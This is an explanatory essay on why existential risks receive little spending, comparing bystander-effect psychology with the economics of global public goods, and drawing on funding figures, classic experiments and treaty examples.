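# Why existential risks are neglected: bystander psychology and global public goods compared

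## What existential risk neglect is and how large it is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose small risks of this kind, while nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and advanced AI pose larger ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones at one in ten. Humanity spends very little on reducing these risks, and writers on the subject have explained this with two ideas borrowed from other fields, bystander psychology and global public goods.

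The bystander effect is the finding in social psychology that a person is less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present. For example, if a smoke alarm is beeping in the corridor of a large apartment block, thirty households might hear it and each assume that another has called the caretaker, so nobody calls.

The economists' explanation starts from public goods, which are benefits that providers cannot withhold from anyone and that one person's use does not diminish. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. A flood bank along a river protects households that refused to pay for it as well as those that paid, so every household has a reason to let its neighbours pay. Protection from extinction is a public good on the largest scale because it benefits every country and most of the people who stand to gain from it do not exist yet.

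In both stories everyone waits for someone else, but for different reasons. The free-rider by the river may fully understand the danger and prefer that others pay. The tenant in the corridor might gladly make the call, and probably would if she were the only one who could hear the alarm.

### Small budgets and neglect

A risk is neglected when people spend less on reducing it than the reduction is worth. Little money goes to existential risk, but that alone does not show neglect. A small budget can be right if the danger is slight, if nobody knows how to lower it, or if earlier work has already removed most of it. Asteroids may be an example of the last case. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, credits better detection with lowering the asteroid risk over recent decades, so a modest budget for what remains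 could be about right.

Existential risk is neglected if the next dollar spent on reducing it would buy more than a dollar's worth of safety. Only neglect in this sense needs a special explanation. A comparison between two budgets, even a striking one, cannot establish neglect by itself because it does not show how much safety the next dollar would buy.

Ord estimated that humanity spent less than 0.001% of gross world product on targeted efforts to reduce existential risk. Gross world product was then roughly $85 trillion, so this was less than about $850 million a year. Ord opened a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank, by comparing this spending with the ice cream market, which was worth some $60 billion in 2018, as NTI's *Risky Business* recounts. He also pointed out that the small office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning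 such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, while an average McDonald's restaurant cost $2.8 million a year to run.

The first of these figures counts only targeted spending, so it excludes spending that lowers existential risk as a by-product, such as ordinary public health work or most clean energy spending. A wider definition would give a much larger number, but it would be a worse measure of how seriously people take extinction.

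### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

These figures are now out of date, at least for AI. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. All of these figures are commitments, and some will be paid over several years, such as $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, so actual spending in 2026 will be lower than the amount committed.

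Manifund, a platform that hosts public grant proposals, tracks funding across the field in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The thirteen funders in its table gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its AI resilience grants, and $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, a target from a hiring page that Longview later took down. Another $100 million is the most that one foundation plans to give to all causes, including animal welfare. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to other funders. But the table omits government programmes and the safety teams inside AI companies, and the latter could be a large omission.

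Even so, if the expectations for 2026 hold, philanthropic funding for AI safety alone will exceed 0.001% of world product, Ord's upper bound for spending on all existential risks together. With world product now at roughly $120 trillion, that is about $1.2 billion. The world would still spend far more on ice cream than on reducing existential risks.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, around 450 times the total in Manifund's table. This figure includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as SpaceX's spending on rockets, and excludes salaries and all other companies.

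A second investment series runs through 2025. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled that year. The total was $581.7 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the report, *Stanford AI Index 2026*. This series covers deals involving privately held AI companies. According to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), it excludes publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending on research or infrastructure. That internal spending makes up most of the $828 billion. Dividing the Stanford total by 2025 safety funding gives about a thousand to one. This ratio and the 450 to one for 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has halved. Neither ratio shows what the right one would be, because data centres are expensive and safety research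 may need far fewer of them.

Headcounts avoid that problem but have others. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The count misses people who work on safety part of the time, and several readers thought it too low for the big laboratories. One noticed that McAleese's revisions to the technical count for earlier years had all been upward, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that a change of method partly explained the revisions.

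In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) makes a bleaker guess that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. For comparison, another of McAleese's readers looked at climate change and found 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in the United Kingdom alone in 2023. However, many of those jobs produce something that customers will pay for, which few AI safety jobs do.

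Ord's bioweapons comparison is harder to update. The convention's support unit depends on dues from member states, which do not always pay. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (Arms Control Law, 2017) reports that unpaid dues threatened to close the unit, which had three staff, in 2017, and that the ambassadors of Russia, Britain and the United States wrote to the other members urging them to pay immediately. Before the members' meeting in December 2025, CBW Events (2025), which follows the treaty's diplomacy, observed that members had not properly discussed the budget since their last review conference, in 2022. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded that the meeting received a report on the convention's finances but could not adopt its programme of work.

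The $1.4 million is a 2019 figure and may differ from the unit's present budget. It also leaves out money that supports the treaty by other routes. *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes a Canadian project that provides 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years for legal help, training and outreach in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. That is sizeable compared with the unit's 2019 budget, but still very small for a treaty against weapons that might end civilisation.

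### How much is a reduction in risk worth?

Whether this spending is too low depends on how much the safety gained by spending more would be worth. David Thorstad, a philosopher who wrote on the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks the usual estimates of that value are too high by many orders of magnitude. If he is right, much of the apparent shortfall disappears.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, then cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. But this is the chance of extinction at any point in those ten million centuries. With a constant risk *r* per century, humanity survives that long with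 probability (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about two in a million. Ord and others put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly small reduction therefore requires the risk in every century to be about a hundred thousand times lower than these estimates.

Thorstad's second objection is that people saved from one catastrophe remain exposed to all the others. He reworks an estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that lowers biological risk by 1%. On their most favourable model, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Including a 20% risk per century from all sources raises the cost to between $50 and $200. Assuming also that the programme lowers risk only in the present century raises it to between $250 and $1,000. On their least favourable model,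 the same two corrections raise the cost to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. His third objection is to the assumption of a large and stable future population, since standard demographic models allow for a steep decline.

Thorstad compares existential risk programmes with the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. That comparison is right for a donor choosing between causes. But governments commonly value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so for them a programme that saves one for $1,000 is an excellent buy. Even if the corrections refute the claim that existential risk should come before everything else, governments may still be spending too little on it, at least on the more favourable models.

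Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that higher estimates of existential risk do not strengthen the case for reducing it, because they also imply that humanity will probably not last long anyway. Thorstad assumes that each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. An effort that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its expected value is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk began at 20% or at 2%, and an effort that reduces only this century's risk can never be worth more than one century.

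The way to answer Thorstad's challenge is to suppose that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%. On Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about three. Thorstad considers a short period of peril followed by lasting safety improbable. Others, including Ord, expect something close to it, and no one has data to settle the question. Thorstad's challenge does not apply to estimates that count only people now alive, such as the economist Charles Jones's, which still support very large spending according to the Australian Treasury lecture.

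### One cause or several

Proponents of each explanation allow for other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applied the bystander experiments to existential risk, calls bystander apathy one possible component of the neglect. Bostrom and Ord, who make the economic argument, list psychological causes alongside free-riding. Ord mentions people's habit of judging a danger by how easily past examples come to mind, which works badly for an event that has never happened, and their weak sense of how much catastrophes differ in scale. He also blames short time horizons in politics, which fit neither explanation neatly. The weight of each cause remains in dispute, and the choice of remedy depends on it. A clear request to a particular person may prompt a bystander to act, but a free-rider who already understands the danger will want to know whether others will contribute.

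## The bystander explanation

Research on the bystander effect began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported, largely inaccurately, that 38 neighbours had watched the attack for more than half an hour and that nobody called the police until she was dead. Commentators blamed moral decay and city life. Two social psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, suspected that the neighbours had failed to act because there were so many of them. They ran experiments and found that people are less likely to help when others are present.

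### Why people in company wait

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act instead. Someone who witnesses an emergency alone knows that only they can help and that they will bear all the blame if they don't. When there are five witnesses, each bears only part of the duty and the blame, and each can assume that someone else has already called for help. This can happen even if the witnesses never see one another.

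Pluralistic ignorance arises when witnesses can see each other and the event is ambiguous. A man lying in an alley might be having a heart attack or sleeping off a drink. Each passer-by glances at the others for a clue while trying to look calm, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. They fail to help because they doubt there is an emergency, not because they are leaving it to others.

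Fear of looking foolish also holds people back. Raising a false alarm in public is embarrassing, and more so in front of a larger audience. This fear helps produce pluralistic ignorance because it gives people a reason to hide their concern.

### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, isolated the first mechanism by keeping the witnesses apart. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom, supposedly with other students about the pressures of college life, but the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening,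 and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

Of the 13 students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before his microphone cut out. Of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, 62% did, as did 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported it, but only 62% of the last group did. The samples were small (31% of 13 is four people), though later studies have found the same pattern.

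The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves or ruining the experiment, and had never decided against helping. Students who believed others were listening said this had made no difference to what they did.

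In the smoke experiment, people could see each other. Smoke seeped into a room where a participant sat alone, with two other participants, or with two actors told to ignore it. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), 75% of people who were alone left to report the smoke. Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three, and only 10% of those sitting with the actors did, even when the room became hazy.

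The 75% figure describes individuals, while the 38% figure describes groups, so they aren't directly comparable. If each of *n* people responds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula makes the results of both experiments comparable.

| Situation | Chance that a given person responds | Chance that anyone responds |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure, one listener | 85% | 85% |
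| Seizure, two listeners | 62% | 86% |
| Seizure, five listeners | 31% | 84% |
| Smoke, one person | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke, three people together | about 15% | 38% |

By the end of the seizure, then, a victim with five listeners was about as likely to get help as a victim with one, because having more possible helpers made up for each one's reluctance. But help came later with five listeners. After 45 seconds, there was about a 50% chance that a single listener had responded, and no chance that anyone in a group of five had. In the smoke experiment, having more people did not make up for each person's reluctance. If three people had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time.

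Stalder (2008) found a similar split in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, a reanalysis of a 1981 review of more than 50 studies. When bystanders knew of others but could not see them, at least one member of a group helped in 89% of cases on average, compared with 82% for people alone. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, groups helped less often than individuals did, although large groups did no worse than small ones. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seldom leaves a victim without any help, and a whole group usually fails to act only when its members see each other doing nothing.

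### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky writes that people sometimes ask him why, if an existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. His long list of possible answers includes overconfidence, the lack of any past extinction to remember, and films in which the world is saved. The last answer is bystander apathy. Perhaps people are asking themselves the same question, and are looking around to see whether anyone else is reacting while trying to appear calm. Someone who waits to find out why others are passive before acting is doing the same thing.

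He also argues that selfishness cannot explain the smoke experiment. The smoke threatened the people in the room, so a selfish person had good reason to report it, and most people who were alone did. Pluralistic ignorance can explain why people in groups did nothing. If the same holds for existential risk, people might do nothing about it while still caring a great deal whether they and their children survive.

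This argument is more convincing for the participants who sat with actors than for the groups of three. In a group of three, a selfish person might hope that someone else would go down the corridor. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which one helper is enough and each person prefers that someone else help. But participants who sat with actors had nothing to gain by waiting for them, because the actors plainly weren't going to move.

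The use of actors raises another problem, which a reader pointed out in a comment on *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post about the same experiments. Of the people seated with actors, 10% reported the smoke. If each person in a group of three had been equally likely to report it, 27% of groups would have done so, but 38% did. The actors may have seemed to know that the smoke was harmless. If so, people may be more likely to stay passive when someone who seems informed, such as a minister or a leading scientist, is calm than when other worried strangers appear calm.

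The bystander effect might explain why people ignore a real danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. People are sometimes calm because they have looked into the matter and found little to fear. Yudkowsky warns against diagnosing a bias in people before showing that they have their facts wrong.

### Later evidence

Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared the famous story with the trial records and found no evidence for 38 passive eyewitnesses. Three of the neighbours who testified had seen Genovese with her attacker, and none of them reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted and scared the man off. Genovese then got up and walked round the corner, out of their sight, and he attacked her again in a stairwell that almost none of the known witnesses could see into. Some residents claimed that neighbours had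 called the police after the first attack, but most of these claims surfaced decades later. Manning and colleagues stress that this does not undermine the experiments, though it does remove the best-known example of a crowd watching and doing nothing.

The bystander effect has held up across many tests. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, and in certain dangerous emergencies it disappeared. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were genuine participants rather than passive actors.

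An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how large the difference can be. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and strong, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help.

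Researchers have since used security cameras to study real emergencies. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, which ranged from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would do so by about 10%. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as intervening, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only spoke up.

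This result is compatible with a bystander effect. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing. As Philpot and colleagues say, their study cannot show what the same people would have done alone. It does show that someone in a street crowd usually helps.

The role of danger is less clear in the camera footage. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers this research, cites a study in which the level of danger made no difference to whether bystanders stepped in. This may be consistent with the experiments if clarity matters more than danger, since bystanders can easily recognise even a minor street fight but might mistake smoke for steam.

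### From a room to a planet

Existential risks are seldom clear in this way. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and there may be no moment when everyone can see that the emergency has begun. If ambiguity makes people look to each other for cues, the bystander effect should be strong here.

On the other hand, the experiments lasted only minutes. In the seizure experiment, nobody who had failed to respond within three minutes ever did. People who worry about AI or engineered pandemics have had years to talk to each other and to publish and read each other's views, so they should have found out that others are worried too. Pluralistic ignorance could last that long only if something kept people quiet. Fear of looking foolish might have kept AI researchers quiet, because for many years those who talked about human extinction risked being taken for cranks.

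Many of the bystanders to existential risk are states and companies. Their staff can still feel embarrassment, and these organisations divide responsibility among them by design. Ord reports in *The Precipice* that when he raised existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, they were often genuinely concerned but felt that dealing with it was above their pay grade. That sounds like diffusion of responsibility, with each official passing the duty upwards until it reaches people who have no time for it. It doesn't sound much like pluralistic ignorance, since the officials admitted, at least in private, that they were worried. But Ord's report is an anecdote, and some of the officials may have been right that they lacked the authority to act, whereas the students in the intercom experiment could always open the door and go for help.

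AI companies fit the analogy even less well. They are only partly bystanders, because they are building the technology that creates the risk.

The largest difference is that no single act ends an existential risk. Darley and Latané's students only had to tell an assistant at the end of the corridor, who would then take over, but someone worried about engineered pandemics has nobody to hand the problem to.

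Diffusion of responsibility does little harm when one helper is enough, because a crowd can make up for the reluctance of its members, as the five listeners did. It could do a lot of harm to efforts to reduce existential risk, which need sustained work by many people and so depend on the total amount of help. At the rates in the seizure experiment, an average of about 1.6 out of five people who know about each other would respond before the microphone cuts out, compared with about 4.3 out of five who each believe they are alone.

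None of these experiments measured how people respond to an existential risk, and Yudkowsky argues from them only by analogy. Schubert (2022), in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, notes that people have cited the bystander effect to explain underinvestment in reducing AI risk, and asks how much it should worry us. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extend Yudkowsky's list of biases to decisions about advanced AI, but they treat these applications as predictions and propose surveys and other studies to test them.

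Such a survey should ask AI researchers how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If most of them underestimated their colleagues' concern, that would be evidence of pluralistic ignorance. There is little point in asking them whether they leave safety to their colleagues, because the students in the seizure experiment said that the other listeners had not affected them, and the timings showed that they had. To test for diffusion of responsibility, an experimenter could instead tell a random half of the participants that many other people were already working on a problem, then compare how much time or money the two halves offered.

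### Remedies

The psychologist Robert Cialdini advises anyone who needs help in a crowd to pick one person and ask that person directly. He did this after a car crash, according to a passage from his book quoted under *Bystander Apathy*. He pointed at one passing driver and told him to call the police, then pointed at two others and told them to pull over. They responded at once, and other drivers who saw them stop began to help.

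Research offers better evidence than this story. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which the bystander effect weakened or disappeared when participants believed that the victim depended especially on them. Stalder describes studies of requests for help sent to students by email or online, in which each student was less likely to help when there were more recipients. An appeal to "governments" to take existential risk seriously is much like an email to a long list. A request to one minister about one decision should work better, though nobody in these studies asked for anything as demanding as a change in national policy.

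A more lasting version of the same remedy is to give a named body the duty. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and reached that target around 2011. Astronomers had known about the danger for much longer, but finding the asteroids had been nobody's job. NASA also had money and telescopes, so its success doesn't show that the duty alone would have been enough. Liability law also names a responsible party, but it works mainly by making that party pay for the harm it causes.

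The Biological Weapons Convention's underfunded support unit is a less encouraging case. Some member states don't pay, even though the unit has a defined job and each state receives its own bill. Confusion about who should act doesn't explain their failure to pay.

In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky claims that telling people about the bystander effect can strongly reduce it, perhaps because the correction is so obvious. The post cites no experiment for this. He also wonders what would happen in a crowd where everyone had heard about the effect, since people might start waiting for each other again.

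If the problem is pluralistic ignorance, the remedy is to make private concern public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed it. The organisers said they wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament.

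The statement made it much harder to believe that only cranks worried about extinction. Its effect on behaviour is hard to judge, because rapid progress in AI was alarming people at the same time. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their companies went on building more powerful systems, even though each knew that its rivals had acknowledged the danger too. The usual defence is that if one company stopped, the others would continue.

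## The global public goods explanation

A company can fully understand the danger of a technology and still be right that its rivals would keep developing it if the company stopped. If it stops, it loses customers and investors, while any safety gained goes to everyone, including the rivals that carried on. Economists think existential risks in general are neglected because of the same mismatch between who bears the losses and who benefits.

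### The argument from Bostrom to Leigh

Bostrom argued in 2013 that safety from existential risk is a public good: no one can be excluded from it (non-excludable), and one person's benefit does not reduce another's (non-rivalrous). Economic theory predicts that markets supply too little of such goods, because each supplier weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefit. Governments face the same problem. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it pays to make extinction less likely, about 96% of the people it protects live elsewhere.

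Countries free-ride on most global public goods, but Bostrom thinks existential safety has a worse problem, because most of its beneficiaries are not yet born. A world state could stop countries from free-riding on each other, but it would still capture only the benefits to people now alive. Future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more effort, and both sides would gain, but they have no way to offer the deal. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, calls this temporal free-riding. The label is slightly loose, since the present generation is saving money at its descendants' expense rather than enjoying a good they have paid for.

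Governments could consider future people anyway, out of conscience, but their usual methods give those people very little weight. Economists often discount future benefits at 3 to 5% a year. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, at 5%, one life today outweighs more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now.

Ord made the same two-part argument in *The Precipice* and added a point about timing. Political institutions developed over thousands of years, but humanity has been able to destroy itself only since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of the neglect may therefore be a lag that would shrink as institutions adapt, though there is no similar reason to expect the neglect caused by free-riding to shrink.

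Leigh's lecture extends the argument to companies and voters. A company can sell a more capable AI model, but a better safeguard also protects its rivals and future generations, who pay the company nothing. Companies therefore invest too much in capability and too little in defence. This is less true of safety features that customers want, such as protection against leaks of their data. The argument is most convincing for safeguards against disasters that would leave no customers alive.

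Voters have little reason to study existential risks. Someone who spends a month reading about engineered pandemics loses that time and still has almost no influence on policy. Politicians also gain little from prevention, because a government that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. Uninformed voters are passive because learning about the risks would benefit them too little to justify the effort, though to an observer they may look much like a crowd of calm bystanders.

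### Ten countries

A simple example shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and when the world spends a total of *G* billion dollars on safety, each country gets a benefit worth 20 ln *G* billion dollars. Doubling the total is then always worth about $14 billion to each country. The next billion is worth about 20/*G* billion dollars to each, so extra spending brings much less benefit as the total grows.

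A country acting alone will pay for another billion only while 20/*G* is greater than 1, so it stops when the total reaches $20 billion, no matter who paid. The ten countries together therefore spend $20 billion, the same amount one of them would have spent if the other nine did not exist.

If the countries decide jointly, the next billion is worth ten times as much. They stop spending when 200/*G* = 1, at $200 billion. Each country then pays $20 billion instead of $2 billion, gains $46 billion worth of safety, and ends up $28 billion better off.

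Suppose future people's stake is 99 times that of the living. The combined stake is then 100 times that of the living alone, so the right total to spend is $20 trillion, about a sixth of world product. A world state that served only the living would spend 1% of that, and ten separate countries would together spend 0.1%.

The economist Paul Samuelson stated the general rule in 1954. Spending on a public good is at the right level when the benefits of the next unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equal its cost:

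MB₁(*G*) + MB₂(*G*) + … + MBₙ(*G*) = MC(*G*)

MB is each beneficiary's marginal benefit and MC is the marginal cost. A country acting alone includes only its own marginal benefit in the sum, while a world state might include everyone's except that of people not yet born.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose the next billion is worth (20/*G*)² to each country, so that its value falls faster as spending rises. Countries acting alone still stop when total spending reaches $20 billion, but the joint total is now only $63 billion, and the right total with future people included is about $630 billion. If there were nothing useful to buy after the first $20 billion, there would be no gap. Nobody knows the real curve for AI or engineered pandemics, so the theory predicts underspending but not its size.

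The size of the shortfall also depends on the countries being identical. Suppose that, on the first curve, one large country has half of the living world's total stake, so that it values spending at 100 ln *G*, and the other nine share the rest equally. The large country will pay until total spending reaches $100 billion. The others pay nothing, because each would have stopped at about $11 billion. Total spending is then half of what the living would choose jointly, up from a tenth when the countries were identical.

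The economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if it has a member with enough at stake to provide the good alone. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that great powers might do this for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, though they warn that great powers acting separately may race each other and undo some of the benefit. Free-riding is therefore a weaker excuse for a country as large as the United States or China than for a small one, but the failure to count future people affects countries of every size.

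### Why the kind of good matters

In the ten-country example, the result depends on the countries' combined spending. Preventing extreme climate change works the same way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. No single country's cuts make much difference, and each country can benefit from the others' cuts without making its own, so the incentive to free-ride is strong.

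Economists call protection a best-shot good when it depends only on the largest single effort. Asteroid deflection is the standard example. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence for the whole planet. A state with enough at stake will do so even if nobody else helps, but several capable states would face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each may wait for another to act, as bystanders might.

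With a weakest-link good, everyone is only as safe as the least careful party allows. Engineered pandemics come close to this, since one laboratory could release a pathogen that spreads everywhere, however careful the other laboratories are. Ordinary free-riding makes no sense in this case, because a country that neglects its own laboratories loses the protection it wanted. If every country wanted only to be safe and could afford the precautions, each would have good reason to match the others. Protection fails when some countries are too poor to take precautions, don't believe in the danger, or expect to gain something, such as a secret weapon, by defecting.

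Blomquist and colleagues find all three patterns in AI safety. Shared testing standards need broad participation, and monitoring has to cover every place where people develop or deploy AI. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) needs only one successful team, but it protects everyone only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it. If using it makes a system slower or more expensive, some developers may not adopt it, so a weakest-link problem can remain even after one team solves the research problem.

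### Do people really free-ride?

The main objection is that people contribute more than the theory predicts. In a typical laboratory experiment, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. The group therefore receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

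The economist John Ledyard reviewed public goods experiments in 1995 and found that first-round contributions were typically 40 to 60% of what players had. This is hard to explain if people are purely free-riding.

Economists reply that this generosity fades as the game goes on. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt pooled a dozen such experiments and found that 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. One reason may be that many people cooperate only if others do. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing whatever the others did. In a group with both types, contributions tend to fall because the first type see the second giving nothing and cut back. Fehr and Gächter had earlier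 found that contributions rose when players could pay to fine each other.

The experiments are evidence against the assumption that everyone is selfish, but groups in them still ended up with too little of the public good. The results also suggest that some people who hold back on existential risk would contribute if they could see others doing so.

In experiments that more closely resemble extinction risk, a group suffers a catastrophe unless its contributions reach a threshold. If the players know where the threshold is, fear of missing it can get them to cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) examines what happens when they don't know. Its results, combined with those of an earlier study, suggest that uncertainty about the threshold may have to fall to between 30 and 10% of its value before groups cooperate. Even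 a warning that narrowed the range did not guarantee success. In one version of the game, a group could guarantee its safety by contributing $132 in total, but groups did not take this precaution. Nobody can say to within 30% how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, so on this evidence fear alone may not lead people to do enough.

States sometimes cooperate too. The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Global Priorities Project cites it as a case in which states resisted the temptation to free-ride, even though the treaty had no central enforcement body and many of its benefits go to future generations. Nearly every state has ratified it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by around the middle of the century.

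Economists answer that the ozone treaty was an unusually good bargain. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (2019), most countries stood to gain more than they paid, and some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. Substitutes for the chemicals were available, scientists agreed on the cause, and the public easily understood the threat of skin cancer. On this account, the states behaved much like the large country in the example above.

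This is a reasonable reply, but economists could use it to explain away any result. If a state contributes, they can say its benefits must have exceeded its costs, and if it doesn't, they can say it must be free-riding. The theory is only testable if someone estimates each state's costs and benefits first, and for most existential risks such estimates are very rough.

### Remedies and their limits

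A treaty can bring countries closer to the total they would choose jointly, but each country has a reason to leave it. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves saves $20 billion. The other nine, choosing what is best for themselves, still pay $20 billion each, so the total falls only to $180 billion. The lost safety costs the country that left about $2.1 billion, so it would take a penalty of more than $17.9 billion to keep it in the treaty.

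There is no world government to impose such a penalty, but *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (2016) describes how treaties can sometimes work without one. Members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, so a country loses something by leaving, though the members who cut back also harm themselves. In the ten-country example, this threat is far too weak to keep countries from leaving.

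Trade can give countries a stronger incentive to cooperate. *Earth stewardship* (2022) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol partly to its threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a similar arrangement for the climate, in which members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. If the benefits are large enough and enough other countries have joined, joining serves a country's own interest.

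Enforcing an agreement on AI would require its members to know who is breaking the rules. Blomquist and colleagues list verification among the unsolved problems and warn that developers may move to countries with laxer rules. Rival states may also fear that while they spend money on safety, their competitors will spend it on weapons. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will keep them from developing their own AI, just as many suspected that limits on emissions would hold back their economies.

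Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could make it sound like everyone's job, which would take some of the pressure off the few companies and states that now bear most of the responsibility for making advanced AI safe. The language used to promote the remedy would then cause diffusion of responsibility, connecting the economic explanation to the psychological one.

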